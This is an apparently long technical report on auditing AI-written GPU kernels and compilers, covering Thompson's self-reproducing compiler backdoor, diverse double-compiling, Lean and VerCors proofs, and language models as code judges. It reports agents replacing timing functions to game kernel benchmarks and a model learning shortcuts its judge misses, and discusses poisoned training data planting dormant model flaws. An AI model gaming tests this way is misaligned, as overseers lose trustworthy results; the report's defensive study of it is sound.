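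Lily detected an average of 90 percent of backdoors in single changes and 83 percent in whole releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2 percent of safe changes and 4.3 percent of safe releases. If one change in 10,000 contains a backdoor, a project would get about 20 false alarms for each real one. Checking these alarms is still far less work than reading all 10,000 changes, particularly since Lily marks the suspicious lines.

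Lily assumes that any meaningful backdoor must make requests to the operating system. This is reasonable for a program that lets an intruder in, but a GPU kernel can do damage just by returning a wrong number. A kernel that occasionally drops one element from a sum makes no such request, so Lily would have nothing unusual to detect.

### A compiler that remembers

Rebuilding a program is also a reliable check only if the compiler has not been compromised. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, everyone gets the same compromised binary, and the build looks reproducible. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how such a compiler could go undetected even if experts read all its source code.

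Thompson's argument begins with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can contain any amount of additional material, which it also reproduces.

Next, Thompson shows that a compiler can know something its source doesn't state. Programmers write `\v` in the language C for a character called the vertical tab, which has the number 11. The C compiler is itself a C program, so someone has to teach it this number once:

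```
if (c == 'v') return 11;      # first version: the number is written out
if (c == 'v') return '\v';    # later version: the old binary supplies the 11
```

After compiling the first version, the programmer can switch to the second. The source no longer contains the number 11, but each compiler binary passes it on to the next.

A binary can pass on behavior in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler to recognize the source code of the Unix login program and add a second password, which he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added another that recognized the compiler's own source and used the self-copying trick to put both changes back in. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. People who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source with the existing binary got another compromised compiler, and the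 login program kept its extra password "with no trace in source anywhere."

Even a careful reading of the source of the login program and the compiler therefore can't rule out the backdoor. Thompson added that he could have used an assembler or a chip's microcode instead, and that such flaws become harder to detect at lower levels. NVIDIA's ptxas works at one of these levels, and outsiders can't even read its source.

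Thompson's original program consists of only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script from 1975. Cox asked him for it after Thompson remarked in 2023 that nobody ever had, and ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period (Cox, 2023, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*). The affected part of the compiler took up 10,724 bytes in the clean version and 12,918 in the compromised one. When Cox recompiled the clean source with the compromised version, he got 12,918 bytes again.

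Thompson had once arranged for another Unix group to copy a compromised compiler. According to Cox, a bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow slightly every time it compiled itself, and the group noticed. Like the slow logins in the xz case, the growth was a side effect that a more careful attacker could have avoided.

Criminals have attacked compilers too. Induc, a worm identified in 2009, attacked the Delphi compiler to make it insert code into the programs it built, according to lecture notes from NYU (2025). Cox says attackers usually have easier methods, since hardly anyone checks whether a downloaded binary matches its source.

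### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect a compiler like Thompson's, based on a suggestion by the programmer Henry Spencer. Suppose a compiler binary, A, is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source. The auditor chooses a second compiler, T, and runs two compilations:

```
X = T(source of A)     # compile the source with the trusted compiler
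Y = X(source of A)     # compile the same source with the result
compare Y with A       # every bit has to match
```

X and A normally consist of different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful to the source, they behave the same way and should produce identical output when they compile the same file. Compiling that source with X produces Y, and compiling it with A reproduces A, so Y and A should be identical.

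If A contains hidden code that it inserts into every new copy of itself, the comparison fails, because T doesn't insert that code and so neither X nor Y contains it. With the program Cox ran, Y would be 10,724 bytes and the suspect binary 12,918.

*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains that the method doesn't require two different compilers to produce the same binary, which people often object is impossible. A trusted compiler, T, compiles the source code of the compiler being checked, A, to produce a third compiler, X. X then compiles the same source code, and the method compares A with the output of X, never with the output of T. T can even produce code for a different type of processor.

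The method also requires that T be able to compile the source. If another compiler built A, such as an earlier version, the first step has to use that compiler's source. The compiler that the source describes must be deterministic, but T doesn't have to be. Small details can spoil the comparison. Two of Cox's compromised binaries differed in six bytes because each contained the name of its source file, `ccevil.c` in one case and `cc.c` in the other.

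Finally, T and the system it runs on must contain nothing that would affect this particular test. T may be slow, have unrelated bugs, or even contain malicious code aimed at another program. The auditor can choose T after the attack and repeat the test with several compilers. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to compromise all of them in a way that leaves the same bits in the result.

Under these conditions, a match proves that the binary corresponds to its source. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small, maliciously corrupted Lisp compiler. A mismatch is weaker evidence, because it may come from a forgotten time stamp or a different setting.

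A match only means that an auditor can learn what the compiler does by reading its source, without having to decipher the binary. It doesn't prove that the source is harmless. In 2016 users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler says his method wouldn't normally detect something like that.

Wheeler knows of at least one application of the technique besides his own tests. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, rebuilt it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical binaries each time. They later got the same result with another compiler, tcc. Wheeler considers the evidence useful but limited, because the first three builds all relied on GCC and the distributions share many components.

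### Building up from 357 bytes

The auditor still needs a reason to trust T. A bootstrappable build can provide one. It starts from a binary small enough for a person to check every byte. This program builds a minimal assembler, the assembler builds a better one, and so on up to a modern C compiler. Malka mentions a starting program of 357 bytes, developed for the Linux distribution Guix.

The Go project uses a related arrangement. Each version of its compiler is built with an earlier release, going back to version 1.4, which was written in C. Cox points out that the compiler never has to compile itself, which leaves no place for a flaw that exists only in a binary. The result still depends on the C compiler used to build version 1.4.

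A short starting program doesn't make the rest of the chain safe. NixOS, another Linux distribution, builds xz early in its own chain, and at that stage it had to use the maintainer's archive because building from the repository required a tool that depended on xz. NixOS therefore distributed the malicious version to its users. The backdoor couldn't reach SSH there, because NixOS doesn't modify SSH in the way the attack required.

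### When a model wrote the source

An auditor could apply Wheeler's method to Claude's C compiler, which is a fixed program. Claude wrote it in Rust, so the first step would be to recompile the Rust compiler that built it. If the rebuilt binary of the C compiler matched the original, the auditor would know that the original corresponds to its source. Wheeler considers this a great help, because developers are used to reading source code. But most of the auditor's work would remain. Somebody would still have to read all 100,000 lines, and no person has the familiarity that comes from writing them.

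The source can also be deliberately misleading. Wheeler cites contests for writing code that seems to do one thing but does another, and a 2003 attempt to slip such code into Linux. He also describes a 2015 demonstration by Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr in which a compiler bug turned innocent-looking source into a backdoor. Reading both the program and the compiler for signs of malice could miss such a backdoor, since the program looks correct and the compiler contains only a mistake. An AI-written compiler with many undiscovered bugs would give an attacker more bugs to exploit in this way.

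The method fails when the model does the translating. GPT-6 Astra's PTX for the same kernel varies from run to run, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. A company can save one version of the PTX and treat it as source from then on. The later steps can then be reproducible, but the model's translation still isn't.

Deterministic software like Thinking Machines' could partly close this gap. An auditor could rerun the translation with the same model, prompt and type of GPU, and expect the same text. A match would show that nobody had altered the PTX after the model wrote it. It wouldn't explain why the model wrote that PTX, because a model has no source code where an auditor could look up its rule for placing barriers. The nearest equivalents are the training data and the training code, but neither contains an explicit description of what the model learned.

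One model may also have written both A and T, which makes a shared mistake more likely. For example, if both binaries convert `\v` (vertical tab) to 12 instead of 11, and the source of A contains only `'\v'`, then T compiles the wrong number into X, X compiles it into Y, and Y matches A exactly. Reading the source would not reveal the mistake, because it appears only in the binaries. Cox's case for the method depends on independent compilers from independent sources, so correlated failures like this undermine it.

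The auditor's freedom to choose T is valuable here because a copy of GCC from 2015 can't contain anything that a language model wrote. That copy can serve as T even if A produces code for a chip that didn't exist in 2015, because T only has to translate A's source into a program that runs on an ordinary processor. If the source uses newer language features, the auditor may have to build several intermediate compilers first.

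### Sabotage by a model

The security expert Bruce Schneier sees a closer parallel with Thompson's attack, and calls this threat the trusting-trust attack "all over again." In passages quoted in *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”* (2025), he argues that attackers could poison a model's training data and exploit the resulting flaws years later, and that further training preserves such flaws.

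A developer who trains a new model on code from an old one may pass on a habit that nobody wrote down, much as the compiler in Thompson's example passed on the number 11. But Thompson's program copied itself exactly, and training doesn't copy anything that reliably. It would take experiments to find out whether a planted habit would survive several generations of models, and the quoted passages don't describe any.

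The unprompted misconduct that laboratories have documented in kernel work consists of benchmark shortcuts. In NVIDIA's tests, for example, agents replaced the timing functions. Such shortcuts raise the score immediately, whereas a dormant flaw has no benefit until someone triggers it, so the shortcuts are poor evidence that models plant dormant flaws on their own initiative. For now that idea remains speculation, at least for kernels.

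The xz backdoor showed that people do sabotage software, and AI-written code makes sabotage easier to hide. An employee could change one line in a 3,000-line kernel written by a model, and colleagues would probably blame the model if they found the change. A company can guard against this by storing the model's output where nobody can edit it and requiring an explanation for every difference between that copy and the code the company builds.

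## How far can machine-checked proof replace reading?

A sum kernel that skips an element only when that element matches one 32-bit pattern will pass almost any set of random tests. It would fail an equivalence check, which must show that two programs give the same result on every allowed input. If machines could check equivalence for any kernel, a person would only have to read the simpler of the two programs, as Yang's proposal assumes. In 2026 they can do so for some kernels, usually by assuming that the chip never rounds.

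### Two ways to add four numbers

A simple loop adds four numbers one after another, while parallel threads would add them in pairs:

```
p = ((a + b) + c) + d    # one after another
q = (a + b) + (c + d)    # in pairs
```

An equivalence checker runs both programs on the symbols a, b, c and d instead of numbers and rewrites the results in a standard form. Over the real numbers, both results become a + b + c + d, so the programs agree on every input. If the second program left out d, the results would differ by d, and the checker could report d = 1 as a counterexample.

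Let a = 100,000,000, b = 1, c = −100,000,000 and d = 1, so the true sum is 2. In 32-bit floating point, a + b rounds back to 100,000,000. The loop then adds c to get 0, and d to get 1. The pairwise version also computes c + d, which is −99,999,999 and rounds to −100,000,000, so its total is 0.

A checker that models rounding has to reject this pair, although most engineers would accept either order. A checker that works over the real numbers accepts it, but would also accept an order that produces far larger rounding errors.

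Translation validation applies equivalence checking to a single compiler run, so nobody has to do what CompCert's developers did and prove the compiler's rules in advance. Alive2, which Lopes, Regehr and colleagues presented in 2021, does this for LLVM. If a pass replaced "x = 0 or x < −3" with "x < −3", such a tool could return x = 0 as a counterexample. Alive2's validation is bounded, so it follows a loop for only a limited number of iterations and can miss a fault that needs more. This is a serious limit for kernels, which tend to spend their time in long loops.

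An AI-written kernel also has no earlier version in a similar language to compare with. Its reference is a PyTorch module that describes operations on whole matrices, while the kernel moves individual numbers between registers. Volta, the verifier that Costa and colleagues extended, avoids this gap by comparing one PTX kernel with another. The reference is then a low-level kernel that somebody has to trust, as *LARK* points out. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) explains that Volta fixes the array sizes and thread numbers to keep the symbolic expressions manageable. In its published evaluation, Volta also checked only the first pair of thread blocks, which is enough only if all the blocks behave alike.

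### From a PyTorch module to a proof in Lean

Researchers at Imperial College London, Cambridge, Edinburgh and EPFL described LARK in November 2026. It compares the kernel directly with the PyTorch module and uses Lean, a proof assistant. People or language models write theorems and proofs in Lean's language, and a small core program checks every step.

LARK takes the PyTorch module, the kernel and a list of the kernel's arguments, with their shapes, number formats and places in memory. The kernel can be in PTX, CUDA or HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Ordinary code, written in advance, turns the kernel into data that can be used in Lean proofs, then prints the data back as text. If the text differs from the original by even one byte, LARK stops. LARK also generates the theorem from the list of arguments, so the language model can't choose an easier one.

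The proof first rules out races by showing that, between two barriers, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. LARK's code usually generates this part of the proof, and a language model tries the cases that the code can't handle. Without races, the order of the threads can't change the result, so the rest of the proof can treat them as running one at a time.

A language model then rewrites the kernel's long list of instructions and jumps as loops and segments, and proves that the new version does the same thing as the original. Finally, it proves that the segments compute what the PyTorch module describes. For a matrix multiplication, it might show that after k iterations of the loop each running total is the sum of the first k products, and that the next iteration adds the next product. This covers a loop of any length.

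Lean rejects any proof step that doesn't follow. LARK also rejects proofs that contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, or that add new axioms. A model's mistakes about the kernel therefore waste time and money but can't get a false theorem accepted.

One of the team's examples is a matrix-multiplication kernel, about 300 lines of PTX, that copies slabs of the matrices into shared memory. Without a barrier at the end of the loop, a thread may overwrite a slab that another thread is still reading. The race proof in LARK then fails, and the counterexample identifies two threads and the memory cell they share.

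The researchers also made 42 faulty kernels, each by changing one thing in a correct kernel, such as an operator, an address or a loop bound. LARK certified none of them. Since Lean shouldn't accept a proof of a false theorem, this mainly tested whether LARK translated the kernels and modeled the GPU correctly.

### Correct kernels that nobody could prove

Success depended heavily on the language model. The researchers gave every model the same kernels to verify, using KernelCraft, a benchmark that several of them had helped build. On 12 single-operation tasks, GLM 5.3 proved ten kernels in PTX, ten in HIP and nine in CUDA. Its smaller version, GLM 5.3 Flash, proved six or seven in each language. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna proved only three, all elementwise, meaning that each output depends on a single input. On five harder tasks, including attention, Claude Opus 5.5 proved every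 kernel and GLM 5.3 proved one.

No model could prove the depthwise convolution kernel in any language, and only GLM 5.3 proved batched matrix multiplication, in HIP. The researchers examined the 16 failed runs on these two kernels in PTX and CUDA and found no false theorem and no fault in either kernel. Every model got stuck on the same argument, which requires following a warp through 16 or 26 steps on the chip's matrix hardware. The HIP kernel for batched matrix multiplication used only one warp per block, which made the proof easier.

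An auditor therefore learns little from a missing proof. LARK uses a language model to diagnose each failure, but three times the model attributed the failure to a kernel that was correct. A second model reviewed those three diagnoses and 17 others that would have ended a run. It disagreed with all three and with eight of the others.

Proofs are also expensive. GLM 5.3's successful PTX proofs used an average of 315 million input tokens, mostly because each attempt resends the conversation so far. The cost was about $73 per proved kernel. That is trivial for a kernel that will run on thousands of chips, but proving all 300 candidates in one search would cost about $22,000. A company would probably test the candidates first and try to prove only the best one.

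### Memory safety is easier to prove

In *ProofWright*, Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025) try to prove both that kernels use memory safely and that they compute the right function. A language model annotates a CUDA kernel, and a verifier called VerCors checks the annotations, which divide up permission to use memory. Each location has a total permission of 1, and a thread needs some fraction of it to read the location and all of it to write there. While one thread can write to a location, no other thread can read or write there, which rules out data races.

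ProofWright proved memory safety and freedom from races for 74 of 100 AI-written kernels for KernelBench's simplest tasks, in about three minutes each. It proved equivalence for only 14, all of them kernels in which each thread computes one output. Proving equivalence for a sum would also require annotations that describe partial results and how they pass between threads, which ProofWright couldn't produce.

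Another 17 kernels failed because of the solver that VerCors relies on. In one case, VerCors rejected a sum of several memory reads but accepted it after the researchers removed the last two terms. All the reads were within bounds, so it should have accepted both versions. The researchers got VerCors to accept the full sum by restricting which facts the solver considered at that point. Such failures may mislead a language model into changing code that was already correct.

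A year later, *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) extended VerCors to newer GPU features, including asynchronous copies and matrix hardware. The team ran the extended tool on 740 programs containing 1,370 kernels, none of which ProofWright could have handled. The tool proved 84 programs safe (11.4 percent), reported possible bugs in 582 and reached no conclusion on 74.

In 311 of the 582, the main finding was an integer overflow, typically at sizes far larger than the benchmark uses. One pooling kernel multiplies the batch size by the number of channels in 32 bits, so it overflows with a batch of 65,536 and 32,768 channels. Another 175 assumed that data start at a convenient memory address. A company that always uses the same array sizes might never encounter either problem, but tests at a fixed size can't find these faults.

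Safety proofs and equivalence proofs catch different errors. A kernel that fills its output with zeros can be safe but wrong. LARK's model of the GPU has unlimited memory, so its theorem doesn't rule out a kernel that returns the right numbers but also writes outside its own arrays. LARK also treats integers as exact, so its theorem doesn't cover the overflows that KernelArmor finds.

### Proofs that include rounding

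In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) compare seven systems for verifying GPU kernels. Only their own system reasons directly about floating-point numbers. It proves equivalence in Lean and uses VerCors for safety. On 30 KernelBench tasks, Claude Opus 5 produced equivalence proofs for all 30 and complete proofs of both equivalence and safety for 22. GPT-5.6 Terra produced 18 and 11, respectively. Opus 5's run took about nine hours and needed no GPU of its own.

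These proofs catch differences that don't appear in exact arithmetic. Floating point has a positive and a negative zero, which compare as equal, but dividing 1 by them gives plus and minus infinity. One of Opus 5's kernels computed relu as `y < 0 ? 0 : y`, which means "0 if y is below 0, otherwise y". Given negative zero, it returned negative zero while the reference returns positive zero, so the proof failed. The model's next version used `y <= 0` and was right for every input, but the system rejected it because its automatic methods couldn't connect that form with the reference, and only a third version passed.

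The exponential function is harder to handle because the floating-point standard doesn't require all chips to round it the same way. Browne and colleagues leave it as an undefined symbol in both the reference and the kernel. The proof holds if both apply the same function to the same number, but they might not if they run on different chips.

The bigger limitation is that the specification for a matrix multiplication fixes the order in which the kernel adds the products. In the four-number example, specifying `p` excludes `q`, and much of a GPU's speed comes from choosing orders like `q`. Browne and colleagues say they weren't trying to produce fast kernels. PyTorch's GPU libraries don't guarantee the specified order, so the theorem relates the kernel to a formal definition, not to the bits PyTorch would return.

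That formal definition comes from *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Lean library where the same model can be interpreted over, for example, exact real numbers, 32-bit floating point or intervals. This lets researchers state which kind of arithmetic a theorem covers. But the proofs don't cover TorchLean's own CUDA kernels, which are treated as "runtime interfaces, not as silently verified code", so a precise definition of attention doesn't guarantee that a fast attention kernel is correct.

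The most useful theorem for a fast kernel would be that its rounded output always stays within a stated distance of the exact answer. That would allow the kernel to add numbers in a different order, but not in one that makes the result badly inaccurate. LARK doesn't prove such a bound. It checks rounding with a GPU test instead, so the result again depends on the chosen tolerance and the sampled inputs.

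### What remains in the trusted base

A valid proof can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the chip if something outside the proof is wrong. The table lists the main parts of the trusted base for a tool like LARK.

| Trusted part | How it could mislead an auditor |
|---|---|
| Specification | It describes a different operation or excludes the inputs that matter |
| Model of arithmetic | It treats a rounded or overflowing result as exact |
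| GPU memory model | The hardware allows an order of reads and writes that the model excludes |
| Translation into logic | The proof is about a program that differs from the kernel |
| Compiler, assembler and driver | They miscompile the verified kernel |
| Proof checker | It accepts a step that doesn't follow |

Testing can reduce some of these risks. The LARK team tested its definition of each GPU instruction against a real GPU on random inputs, and found that it had defined an exponential instruction as eˣ when the hardware computes 2ˣ. Without that test, Lean could have accepted proofs about an instruction that doesn't exist, much as CompCert's proof relied on an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. Some assumptions are harder to test, such as the principle that race-free threads can run in any order, which comes from earlier research and which the team hasn't proved in Lean.

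The translation into logic is easier to inspect. LARK prints each kernel back as text, so people mainly have to trust the printing code. For PTX, that is 320 lines, compared with 1,405 for the code that reads the kernel. Browne and colleagues rely on a translator that turns the parallel CUDA kernel into a sequential program, and they acknowledge trusting it to be accurate.

None of these tools covers ptxas, because their proofs stop at PTX or above. A proof about CUDA code also relies on the compiler that turns CUDA into PTX. An auditor who wants to cover these steps still has to test the binary on the chip.

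Proof checkers also differ in how much software they rely on. A LARK proof comes as a separate project that anyone can recheck with the public Lean software, without running LARK. A VerCors result depends on VerCors itself, on a second verification program beneath it, and on a solver. KernelArmor's extensions alone changed about 20,600 lines of code, and a mistake in any of them might let an unsafe kernel through.

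### A short specification can still be wrong

The argument for replacing code review with proof is that people can read the trusted parts once. The specification is as short as Yang's reference programs, and it applies to every kernel for an operation, on every chip. An expert could spend a week on the specification and the model of the GPU, then leave the kernels to the checker. The expert would need to understand both Lean and the operation, which few people do, but the work doesn't grow with each new kernel.

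All of this depends on the specification meaning what people think it means. *ProofWright* prints an example in which it does not. A correct formula for relu is (x + |x|) / 2, but the printed annotation, which a language model derived from the formula, omits the parentheses and requires x + |x| / 2. The kernel below it has the same mistake. For x = 2, both give 3 instead of 2, so a verifier that compares them would not detect the error. This may be just a slip in the printed example, and Chatterjee and colleagues say they checked the annotations in their evaluation by hand. They hope to replace the language model in this step with ordinary code.

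A specification can also be empty. Consider a contract of this form:

```
requires n > 0 and n < 0     # no number satisfies this
ensures  the output is correct
```

If a contract's requirement can never be met, every kernel satisfies the contract, even one that does nothing, because the promise applies only when the requirement holds. The flaw is less obvious in a contract that requires exactly 256 threads per block. Such a contract can be true and useful, but it guarantees nothing if the program launches the kernel with 512. ProofWright's language model often required specific numbers like this to make the proof easier, and the researchers checked only that the requirements weren't trivially impossible to meet. LARK uses one standard set of requirements and includes a proof that some input can always meet them.

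Even in LARK, a language model helps write the formal version of each PyTorch module. No proof covers this step, so the team tests the result against PyTorch on random inputs. Random testing is less worrying here than for a kernel, because the definition is short enough to read and exists before anyone writes the kernel, so nobody can tailor it to hide a particular flaw. But if nobody reads the definition, the proof depends on those random tests.

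### Which kernels are within reach

The LARK team also tried ten kernels from widely used open-source projects, such as vLLM and SGLang, and verified nine. LARK rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel from the project llm.c, because one thread reads a cell while another may be writing to it. The kernel then discards the value, so its output is still correct, and engineers could reasonably disagree about whether this is a bug. After a change to one line, Opus 5.5 completed a proof.

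Verifying nine of ten kernels is less impressive than it sounds, because the team first rewrote each kernel into a form that LARK accepts. Many of the changes only rearranged the code, but in eight of the nine verified kernels, at least one change altered what the kernel does. For example, some 64-bit positions became 32-bit ones. One vLLM kernel multiplies by weights compressed to 4 bits, and the team removed the step that unpacks them, so the theorem covers a simpler kernel than the one vLLM runs. The paper lists these changes.

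LARK also rejects kernels that use certain features, including atomic operations, asynchronous copies, 8-bit formats and bfloat16. This rules out many training kernels and many of the fastest kernels for recent chips. Still, on the 14 tasks for which a vendor library existed, the PTX kernels that LARK verified ran on average 1.46 times as fast as the best one, although the arrays were fairly small. But NVIDIA's library was 1.3 times as fast at batched matrix multiplication, using instructions that LARK doesn't support. Extending LARK takes specialist work, and adding CUDA support to the original PTX version took up to 39 person-days.

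None of these kernel tools covers communication between chips, and TrainVerify's proofs rely on the kernels and communication libraries being correct. A complete proof of a large training run would have to combine such results with proofs about the compiler and rounding, and nobody has come close to doing that.

More kernels can be proved safe when the model writing them must pass the verifier's checks. Chatterjee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 optimize kernels for 11 tasks, seven times each, and accepted a new best version only if KernelArmor had proved it safe. All 77 runs ended with a verified kernel, whereas only 12 of 77 final kernels were provably safe without this rule. Average speed with the rule was 99 percent of the average without it. The usual repairs, such as replacing a 32-bit calculation with a 64-bit one, had no measurable effect on speed. A check took a median of 12 minutes,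 and model fees in the larger study were about $2.26 per kernel.

Those proofs cover safety but not correctness, and the fastest kernels for matrix multiplication call NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which KernelArmor assumes is correct. Even so, a company could adopt such a rule now. It could also require an equivalence proof over the real numbers for any new kernel that uses only supported features. Its experts could then review only the specification, the rounding and the kernels that no tool can verify.

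## What happens when AI also writes and runs the checks?

A language model, instead of a human expert, could review the kernels that no proof tool can handle by reading them, writing tests and running those tests. The strongest evidence for this comes from compilers. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes how a compiler engineer with a decade of experience at Google, Waymo and OpenAI used models to look for bugs.

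### A fuzzer that nobody read

A fuzzer is a program that feeds random inputs to other software to make it fail, as Csmith does with compilers. In January 2026 Lebar and OpenAI's Codex wrote one for LLVM. In a few weeks it found five bugs in one optimization pass, then slowed down. In May he tried the same technique on ptxas, NVIDIA's closed compiler. He expected only a handful of bugs, because he couldn't run the compiler's passes separately or repair a bug that the fuzzer kept hitting.

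Three days later he had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiles, and after another week about 80, though some probably share a cause. Models had written the whole fuzzer, and Lebar never looked at its code. The models chose which PTX instructions to test and which sequences were safe to use. After each find, they shortened the failing program and changed the fuzzer so that it wouldn't keep hitting the same bug. Lebar attributes the improvement since January to better models. The method worked about as well on the part of LLVM that generates code for AMD's GPUs, and AMD had fixed five of those bugs by the time he published.

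When the fuzzers slowed down, Lebar asked Claude to read LLVM's source code instead, with 50 agents working at a time. The agents reported a bug every four minutes in the AMD code and almost two a minute in the code for ordinary x86 processors. In one afternoon he spent more than $10,000 and collected hundreds of plausible bugs.

In the most serious bug, LLVM turned an atomic store into two ordinary stores. An atomic store writes a value in a single step, so other threads see either the old value or the new one. If a program changes 1999 to 2000 in two steps, first replacing 19 with 20 and then 99 with 00, another thread may read 2099, a value nobody stored. Lebar estimates that such code works 99 percent of the time and corrupts data the other 1 percent. A fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding the bug.

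He had examined only about 30 of the agents' reports when he wrote the article. The bugs they described were less severe on average than the fuzzer's, and some weren't bugs, so "hundreds" is the number reported, not the number confirmed. He would still skip the fuzzer next time if he had the budget. In an update on June 1, he estimated that a newer Claude model had cut the cost of finding each significant bug to perhaps a fifth, with "very large error bars".

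### Why a bug needs less trust than a clean report

Lebar did not need to read the fuzzer because each bug came with its own evidence, a short program that behaves differently after compilation. This evidence depends on the model having chosen safe instructions, since a program that breaks PTX's rules may legitimately give different results. But an engineer can check whether a short program breaks those rules without knowing anything about the fuzzer. AMD's five fixes independently confirm that at least those bugs were real.

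A fuzzer that finds nothing provides no such evidence. The compiler may be correct, or the fuzzer may be generating programs that are too simple or comparing the wrong values. The agents reported a bug every four minutes in the same code where Lebar's AMD fuzzer had been taking hours to find each new one, so the fuzzer's slow pace was not good evidence that few bugs were left.

A clean report is stronger evidence when the reviewer misses fewer faults. If one kernel in 100 has a serious fault and the reviewer raises no false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault to 0.1 percent when the reviewer misses one fault in ten, but only to 0.6 percent when it misses six in ten. A reader can't tell these two cases apart from the clean report alone. But a failing program is equally convincing whether the reviewer that found it is good or bad.

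Many reports from models that read code are less certain than that, because they explain a fault without demonstrating it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on correct and faulty solutions and found that they tend to criticize correct code, and do so more often with more elaborate prompts. Suppose a reviewer flags 90 percent of faulty kernels and 20 percent of correct ones. If ten of 1,000 kernels are faulty, it would flag nine faulty kernels and 198 correct ones. An engineer could eliminate most of the 198 by requiring a failing input with each report. But this rule would also discard real faults that are hard to trigger, such as the split atomic store, so someone who knows the hardware still has to consider serious claims that come without a demonstration.

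False alarms do more harm when the reviewer also edits the code, because an unnecessary edit may break a correct program. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), in which Claude and Codex review each other's programs, therefore counts both the programs a review repairs and those it breaks.

### Models as judges of kernels

Some systems that write kernels already use language models as judges. Lange and colleagues built three for Sakana's robust-kbench, one each to look for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numbers. In each round, the system generated eight kernels and tested the four with the most favorable verdicts on a GPU. The compilation judge was right 82 percent of the time, the memory judge 80 percent and the numerical judge 73 percent.

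These figures are rough because the researchers tuned each judge on only 30 kernels. The set was a balanced mix of correct and faulty kernels, so guessing would score about 50 percent. With so small a sample, a measured accuracy of 73 percent could mean a true accuracy anywhere from about 56 to 86 percent. Current models may also do better than those of 2025. But the judges don't have to be very accurate, since the final decision depends on the GPU test. A wrong verdict wastes a little GPU time or loses a good candidate. Lange and colleagues report that the filter raised the success rate in hardware tests by up to 30 percent.

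The company Makora gave its judge more responsibility. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* describes how it trained GPT-5 to write Triton kernels and used GPT-5 again to detect benchmark shortcuts. First, an ordinary program follows every name that the code refers to and requires at least one custom kernel among them. This rejects a kernel that the code defines but never mentions. It would accept code like this, however:

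```
if self.kernel is None:           # always true
    return pytorch_attention(q, k, v)
else:
    return custom_attention(q, k, v)
```

The custom kernel appears in the second branch, which never runs. Only the judge can catch this. Its prompt lists known shortcuts, and the judge can also flag unfamiliar ones. The paper's description of the judge gives no error rate. Misses matter more here than in Sakana's filter. Training rewards whatever gets past the judge, so the model will learn to use any shortcut the judge consistently misses. The writer also started out as the same model as the judge, so both may well miss the same things.

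GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing software, uses a judge called HackDetector to look for shortcuts. HackDetector takes the majority of several GPT-5 verdicts on each solution. Voting removes occasional slips, but not a mistake that GPT-5 makes nearly every time. The developers tuned the system by checking cases it had flagged, which reduces false alarms but doesn't show how many shortcuts the judge missed.

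### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

covariance = ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation, ρ, is 0 if one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's. If two reviewers with the same miss rate always miss the same faults, it is 1. When each misses 10 percent, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

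| Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches almost half of what the first one misses. But a company that assumed independence would expect 1 percent of the faults to get through, and 5.5 percent would. The error grows relative to the prediction as reviewers improve. If each misses only 1 percent, the prediction under independence is that both will miss one fault in 10,000, but at a correlation of 0.5 both miss about one in 200.

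Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers have never influenced each other, because some faults are hard for all of them to see. Suppose about 18 percent of faults are hard to see, and each reviewer misses 55 percent of those and catches all the easier ones. Each reviewer then misses about 10 percent of all faults. Two reviewers who judge every hard fault separately will both miss 0.18 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 5.4 percent, of all faults. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind lowers the share that everyone misses to 3 percent. If their errors were independent across all faults, it would be 0.1 percent.

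### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers had the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides each answer. This works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

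At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

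Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault the researchers had analyzed affected programs from both universities.

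Some shared faults resemble the numerical errors in kernels. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic for the angles in question, but a computer may not distinguish the cosine of a very small angle from 1, the cosine of zero. In 32-bit floating point, for example, the cosine of 0.0001 radians rounds to exactly 1. Other programmers checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

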